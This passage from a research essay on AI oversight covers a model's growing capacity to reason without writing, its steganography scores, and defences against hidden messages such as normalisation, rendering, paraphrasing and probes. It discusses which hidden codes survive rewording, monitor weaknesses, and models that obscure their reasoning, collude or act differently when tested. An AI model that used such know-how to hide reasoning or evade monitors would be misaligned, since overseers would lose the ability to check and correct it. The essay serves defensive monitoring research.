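Here h is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The earlier model GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under one minute to about an hour.

The method couldn't give a reliable estimate for Astra. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the tests, and its success on the rest didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer, so the fitted curve was nearly flat and the point where it crossed 50% was very uncertain. To make the estimate more stable, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with problems 2 to 96 hours long and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The table shows how this changed the horizon and the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

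| Tests in the calculation | Half succeed | 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer tests | 2.5 hours | 1 minute |
| The same, with ten imaginary tests | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 tests | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| The same, with ten imaginary tests | 25.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The researchers put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every problem longer than two hours, and suggested saying only that Astra's horizon, if it has one, is above 8 minutes. I think the objection is right about the halfway mark. The last column of the table varies less, since under any of the assumptions, the tasks Astra reliably completes in its head take a person a minute or two.

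Astra's horizon also varied widely by skill, which the average doesn't show. Among the tests that each gave a usable result, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on judging another agent's actions, and the middle result was 2 to 3 minutes. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of abstract puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. A single figure for mathematics is a poor guide to how long a plan Astra could make without writing it down, because planning may resemble sudoku more than algebra.

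Four of the 37 tests covered steganography skills such as writing, decoding and detecting hidden messages. Astra scored within 5 points of GPT-5.5 on each of these, while its average gain across all 37 tests was 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 already did well on some of the four, which left less room for improvement. Even so, Astra made hardly any progress in steganography despite its large gains in unwritten reasoning, at least when it couldn't write out its reasoning first.

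Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who built the tests made a median prediction that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their later estimate for Astra is even roughly right, it got there some years earlier than they predicted.

### Whether the decline can be reversed

AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. One response is to make developers measure and report them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended this in 2025, and Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file such reports with the AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of specific indicators, so that outside evaluators can follow the trend and developers have a stronger reason to keep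 reasoning readable.

Training might also restore some of the monitorability it has removed. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. No monitor takes part, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The extra stage improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Earlier training had compressed the reasoning of one and taught another to obscure its reasoning. In models with no such damage, the extra stage made unsafe answers easier for monitors to predict and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

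The reward is based on mutual information, so in principle a model could earn it by reasoning in a private code. Other readers' predictions improved, which suggests that this didn't happen in these experiments. Such training also can't do much about a problem that a model solves before it writes anything, since a short, accurate account of the answer would already be informative about the output.

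## Ways for overseers to read or remove hidden meaning

An overseer who can't influence a model's training can still change the text before reading it. Software can clean up the characters or render the text as an image, and another model can reword it. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its internal activity.

Changing a private copy of a transcript may reveal hidden meaning to the overseer, but the agent still reads the original. Changing the text before the agent reads it keeps the hidden meaning from the agent, but the agent also loses any legitimate meaning that the change destroys.

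### Normalising characters and spacing

Unicode often has several ways to store essentially the same text, and *normalisation* reduces them to one. The mild form, NFC, merges only spellings that Unicode treats as equivalent, such as the two ways of storing ñ. The stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters, so an extra-wide H becomes an ordinary H. This can damage a text, for example by turning 10² into 102. Neither form deletes variation selectors or converts the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin a.

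The Unicode Consortium maintains a separate table that maps about 6,565 characters to others they resemble. paultendo notes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. For example, NFKC normalization changes the old-fashioned long s (ſ) to s, but the table maps it to f, which it resembles. An overseer who used the table to rewrite a historical document would introduce spelling mistakes.

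Deleting every invisible character damages text in languages that need some of them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) discusses two, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner, which control whether neighbouring letters connect. In Persian, the same six letters mean "names" without a non-joiner and "a letter" (correspondence) with one before the fifth. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without its non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala looks wrong without its joiner. Removing these characters would misspell ordinary words for millions of people, though it would have no effect on English.

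The Consortium's rules are for identifiers such as usernames and web addresses, and it says that restricting a character there doesn't affect its use in ordinary documents. Even for identifiers, it advises systems that want natural spelling to allow joining characters where a script needs them, for instance where a non-joiner separates two letters that would otherwise connect. An overseer could use the same rule and flag joining characters only where it doesn't allow them. Some unneeded ones would still get through, because Tamil needs a joining character in only one case and most of the Tamil sequences the rule allows look the same with or without it.

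Spacing has similar problems. Here is a small table of hours worked, followed by a short Python program:

```
          Mon   Tue
Anna        9
Ben               4
```

```
total = 0
for price in [5, 7]:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

A cleaner that collapses every run of spaces and line breaks into one space produces this:

```
Mon Tue Anna 9 Ben 4
total = 0 for price in [5, 7]: total = total + price print(total)
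```

The first line no longer shows that Ben worked on Tuesday. The second is no longer a valid program, and it is ambiguous. The original prints 12. If its last line had been indented like the one above it, the program would have printed 5 and then 12, but the cleaned text would have been the same.

It is therefore usually better to keep the original, clean a copy, and list the code point and position of each removed character. A long list of invisible characters in an English email is suspicious even if no one can decode them.

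Overseers can't rely on ordinary text cleaning to remove hidden meaning, since the invisible ownership marks of Li, Eichler and colleagues survived it. Models can also produce text that carries hidden meaning. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model learned, under training pressure, to get past a simple text filter by changing characters.

### Showing the text as a picture

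Software can draw a text in a font and give the overseer the image, so that the overseer sees the text as a person would. In the image, columns line up and a face made of characters looks like a face. For graphics code such as an SVG file, the overseer has to run the drawing instructions, because drawing the file's characters only produces a picture of code.

The best evidence for this approach is that GPT-5 recognised far more of Jia and colleagues' drawings from images than from text, and that images also helped with Lo and colleagues' larger grids. Neither test involved a monitor judging an agent's conduct from a picture of its transcript.

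The software has to use a fixed-width font and leave long lines unbroken. One picture at normal reading size may not be enough, given how much shrinking the images helped Qwen2.5-VL. Giving models the text along with the image often lowered their scores, so a developer would probably do better to run the monitor once on the text and once on the image, and investigate when the two verdicts differ.

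A picture of text loses everything that has no visible shape. A Cyrillic letter becomes indistinguishable from its Latin lookalike, invisible characters vanish, and a tab looks like a run of spaces. A rendered SVG file also omits the comments in its code and any shapes outside the frame or behind other shapes. An overseer who replaced the text with its picture would lose the carriers of hidden meaning that a list of code points reveals.

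### Rewording and its limits

A message can also be hidden in word choice, such as "big" instead of "large". A cleaned copy or a picture of the text would preserve that message. The standard remedy is *paraphrasing*, in which a separate model rewrites the text in different words while trying to keep its meaning.

An early test is by Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They used programs to hide random messages in models' answers, had GPT-3.5 reword the answers, and checked how often a decoder could still recover the whole message. The programs could do things that models of the time probably couldn't, so the test was meant to overestimate what a model could hide. If a message has n bits and arrives intact a fraction f of the time, the hidden capacity per answer is roughly

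C ≈ f · n − H(f)

where H(f) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given message arrived. A 30-bit message that survives 8% of the time gives a capacity of about 2 bits. Rewording almost always reduced the capacity to less than that, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a single answer can hold very little hidden information, but a long chain of thought can run to 100 kilobytes and could hold 300 bits, enough for 37 characters of text at 8 bits each. Roger and Greenblatt therefore proposed rewording the text at several points during the reasoning, so that the model never has much hidden information to work with at once.

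Rewording barely affected the quality of solutions to maths problems, but it lowered scores on a broader set of instructions by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expected rewording to cause more problems where exact wording matters, as in poetry, and in code, where a paraphraser may fail to identify which steps it can safely swap. They also wanted the paraphraser to be weaker than the model it checks, so that it can't read a hidden message and preserve it. But a weak paraphraser may not understand the text well enough to rewrite it.

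### Anthropic's test with reworded reasoning

In 2023, researchers had to plant hidden messages to study them. Two years later, in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger at Anthropic tested whether a real reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had learned during reinforcement learning to use the form of its reasoning to store extra information. For example, the model might use a numbered list for one intermediate result and bullet points for another.

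The experiment began with 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of the model to correct answers in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded each one, following rules that standardised the style and choosing its words with some randomness. Roger left out the pairs whose length had changed by more than 25%, roughly a tenth of the total. Roger then trained two students from the base version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been through reinforcement learning. One learned from the original reasoning and the other from the reworded version. If the original wording had carried information that the model needed, the second student should have done worse.

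The two students' accuracy was very close on 1,500 attempts at competition problems from MATH, a standard collection. A second rewording, done in separate chunks and therefore less consistent in style, gave slightly lower scores. Weaker base models did much worse overall, but learning from original or reworded text again made little difference.

Two other students did poorly, which showed that the reasoning itself mattered. One learned to answer with no reasoning, and the other learned to count from 1 to 3,000 first, which gave it extra computation but no relevant content. Roger also deleted words at random, expecting this to break a fragile code. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, but the drops were equally large for original and reworded text. It is hard to conclude anything from this, because text missing a fifth of its words is hard to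 learn from whether or not it hides a code.

The published samples show that the rewording sometimes changed the meaning. In one, the original text gives the correct value for the cosecant of 330°, −2, followed by a plan to double-check it. In the paraphrase, a statement that the answer is wrong comes before any check. If anything, the result is more convincing because the scores stayed so close despite such errors.

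### What a null result can rule out

The result covers only mathematics and one early version of one model. A model might write ordinary English about algebra but not about a task on which overseers penalise certain thoughts. The test is also too coarse to detect small effects. If both students were right about 80% of the time, their scores over 1,500 independent attempts each would typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. Hidden reasoning that a model used once in a thousand tasks would not show up.

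The bigger uncertainty is how much of a code the rewording destroys. If the benefit of a code shrinks in proportion to the damage, then

benefit of the code ≈ (drop in score after rewording) / (share of the code destroyed)

A drop of 1 point would mean the code's benefit was 1 point if rewording destroyed the whole code, but 5 points if rewording destroyed only a fifth of it. If rewording destroyed none of the code, the comparison would not measure the benefit.

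Anwar and colleagues measured that share for the six codes they planted in loan summaries. They used two paraphrasing prompts. The milder one adapted Anthropic's prompt from maths to prose, and the more thorough one told the paraphraser to disrupt formatting, wording, sentence structure and unusual characters. The table shows how often the receiver still made the right decision after paraphrasing. Without paraphrasing, the receiver was always right, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

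| Difference that carried the code | Milder rewording | Thorough rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risks | 100% | 95% |
| Good or bad reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The milder rewording completely removed only one of the six codes. With the lists, it removed 4 of the 50 points above guessing, or 8% of the code, so a benefit of about 12 points could show up as only a 1-point gap between two students. The codes were also very simple. But the paraphraser here was a smaller open model working on prose, and Anthropic's may have done better on maths.

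The thorough version also damaged information relevant to the decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code, so a lower score after this rewording does not prove that there was a code. The score of 38% for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing, perhaps because the rewording often swapped one word for the other.

The test can't detect hidden meaning that survives rewording. A perfect paraphraser keeps the facts and their slant, so it also keeps any code made of them. The test can also miss a code that the original model uses, because a student might fail to learn it from 10,000 examples. Both students would then score the same, whether or not paraphrasing had removed the code.

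Anthropic has repeated the comparison with later models, and Anwar and colleagues discuss its use for Claude Opus 4.6. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result in Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos. They take it as a sign that current models can cope with some kinds of rewording if trained to. Without such training, they report, rewording can moderately lower performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt. They add that it is unclear how much current models depend on their exact wording, and recommend that companies measure this.

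I think Anthropic's results are fairly good evidence against a code that is useful, frequent in mathematics and destroyed by rewording. The steganographic gap is the better test for codes that survive rewording.

### Rewording while the model works

Paraphrasing can also serve as a safeguard while an agent is working. After each step, another model rewrites the reasoning, and the agent continues from the new version. Rewording only at the end, or only occasionally, doesn't provide this safeguard because, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, a model could do many hidden steps between two rewordings and then plainly state the conclusion, which the paraphraser would preserve.

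Frequent rewording takes a lot of extra computation, because a model normally stores its intermediate results for the text so far and must recompute them whenever the text changes. It also distracts the model. In an exploratory trial in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any rewording. Sheffield and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-security uses, or rewording occasional samples of an agent's work to see whether its behaviour changes. They also suggest keeping the original text, because a paraphraser may drop a revealing remark that the task didn't need.

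It is harder to decide whether the paraphraser should also run during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this could keep a model's language from drifting, because a model that wrote in a way the paraphraser misunderstood would get worse results. But the model might learn codes that survive that paraphraser. The alternative is to train without a paraphraser and add one only when the model is in use. If performance then stays the same, the model probably doesn't depend on a code that the paraphraser would break. If training without a paraphraser does lead to a code, the paper suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards, since a code adapted to the first might not survive the second.

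### Probes as monitors

Reading a model's internal activity doesn't change the text, so it preserves all legitimate meaning. In principle, it could also reveal a code that survives every rewording, if the model represents what the code means.

To use a probe as a monitor, a developer trains it on labelled examples, chooses a threshold, and investigates whatever scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Mohsin and Rahman's collusion probe caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. If a developer ran it on 100,000 groups of agents, 10 of which were colluding, then at those rates it would flag four or five of the colluding groups and about 1,000 honest ones, so investigators would have to check more than 200 cases for each real one. That could be acceptable for a first screening followed by a more careful check, but not for a system that shuts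 agents down automatically.

Performance on unfamiliar inputs is even more important, since nobody can supply labelled examples of a code that nobody has seen. Results so far are mixed. Rose and colleagues' collusion probes carried over to a new game, but probes of that kind couldn't tell colluders from agents that had refused, and Bassi and Tomar's probe for nested brackets did far worse on new examples. A probe can score high on data that resembles its training examples and still have either problem.

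Taylor, a researcher on AISI's oversight work, writes that developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced ways of reading a model's internals remain experimental. He recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, because a probe that worked before training might fail afterwards.

### Turning activity into words

Researchers have also trained models to describe internal activity in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, these descriptions could reveal something nobody had thought to look for. In a *natural language autoencoder*, a model turns a vector of internal activity into text, and training favours text from which the original vector can be rebuilt. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses words instead of a long list of numbers.

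But such training rewards descriptions for being informative, not for being clear. Sheffield and colleagues do not count the output of such an autoencoder as readable text in their measure if it has been strongly optimised, because the words may have become a stand-in for numbers. If a description said "calm blue harbour" because that phrase helps to rebuild the vector, and not because the model was representing a harbour, the overseer would have a new text with a hidden meaning.

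Overseers could reword the description and check whether the vector can still be rebuilt from it. Failure to rebuild it would suggest that the exact wording carried information. Success would be less conclusive because, as Sheffield and colleagues observe, a system could learn to store arbitrary numbers in sentences whose meaning survives rewording but has nothing to do with what the model was thinking.

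It is safer to test descriptions on cases where the answer is known. SALVE, the method for screening training data, also turns vectors into words. It failed in only 10% of runs when the teacher's preference came from a prompt, but was much less reliable when the preference came from a steering vector. The steering vector is the more realistic test of an unfamiliar input, because a trait that a model picked up in training may not match any sentence.

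### How each source of evidence may weaken

All of these methods depend on properties of today's models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how long those properties are likely to last, using interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The table lists the main sources of evidence and some of the ways each could weaken.

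| Source of evidence | Value at present | How it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative source for monitoring | Models may reason in internal states instead of text |
| Actions | A minimum level of oversight, best where harmful acts are obvious | Models may do work that people find hard to judge |
| Behaviour in tests | Helps auditors find problems before release | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
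| Memory and messages between agents | Mostly text, so overseers can read them | Models may store vectors, or keep changing their weights during use |
| Internal activity | Simple probes in some products | Concepts may shift in training or stop resembling human ones |
| Training for honesty | Mostly early research | Honesty in training may not carry over to real use |

Hidden meaning can make written reasoning misleading without leaving a visible trace, but it can't hide an agent's actions. If a picture in a comment leads an agent to delete files, a monitor that missed the picture can still detect the deletion. However, this evidence may arrive too late. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* also reports that experts disagree about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm.

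A more specific limitation of honesty training is that the model may be unaware of a problem, which Taylor notes usually makes the problem much harder to find. A teacher model that passes on a love of owls through its choice of numbers is probably unaware that it does so, and asking it to be honest about the numbers would not help.

*Loss of Oversight* recommends using several kinds of evidence and keeping the most informative kinds out of training, so that models don't learn to satisfy the checks developers rely on. Taylor adds that researchers should find out which methods tend to fail together. That seems important for the methods in this section, because if the same model reads the original transcript, the cleaned copy and the reworded copy, it could miss the same thing in all three. Agreement between its verdicts would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

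### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table below matches the carriers of meaning to the four approaches. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far measured the combination, and any effect given after it is only a prediction.

| Carrier | Normalising | Rendered view | Paraphrasing | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Tested: marks survived six ordinary cleaning pipelines | Untested; hides them | Untested; should remove most | Untested |
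| Look-alike characters | Untested; NFKC misses many | Untested; hides them | Untested; should remove most | Untested |
| Columns and grids | Untested; collapsing spaces destroys them | Tested: clear advantage on large grids | Untested | Tested: probes identified table columns with at least 98% accuracy |
| Heading and list style | Untested | Untested; should show it | Tested: mild rewording removed almost nothing, thorough rewording removed much of it | Untested |
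| Pictures made of characters | Untested; collapsing spaces destroys them | Tested: GPT-5 scored 88%, against 56% from text | Untested | Partly tested: features found, but no error rates |
| Graphics code | Untested; little effect | Untested; should show the drawing | Untested; may break the code | Partly tested: features found, but no error rates |
| Choice of words and sentence form | Untested; no effect | Untested; no effect | Tested: decoding fell from 100% to between 38% and 84% | Untested |
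| Choice and slant of facts | Untested; no effect | Untested; no effect | Tested: decoding stayed at 95% to 100% | Untested |
| Strings that people can't read | Untested | Untested; no effect | Tested as translation: exact original recovered for 56% to 66% | Tested: classifiers detected them in small models |
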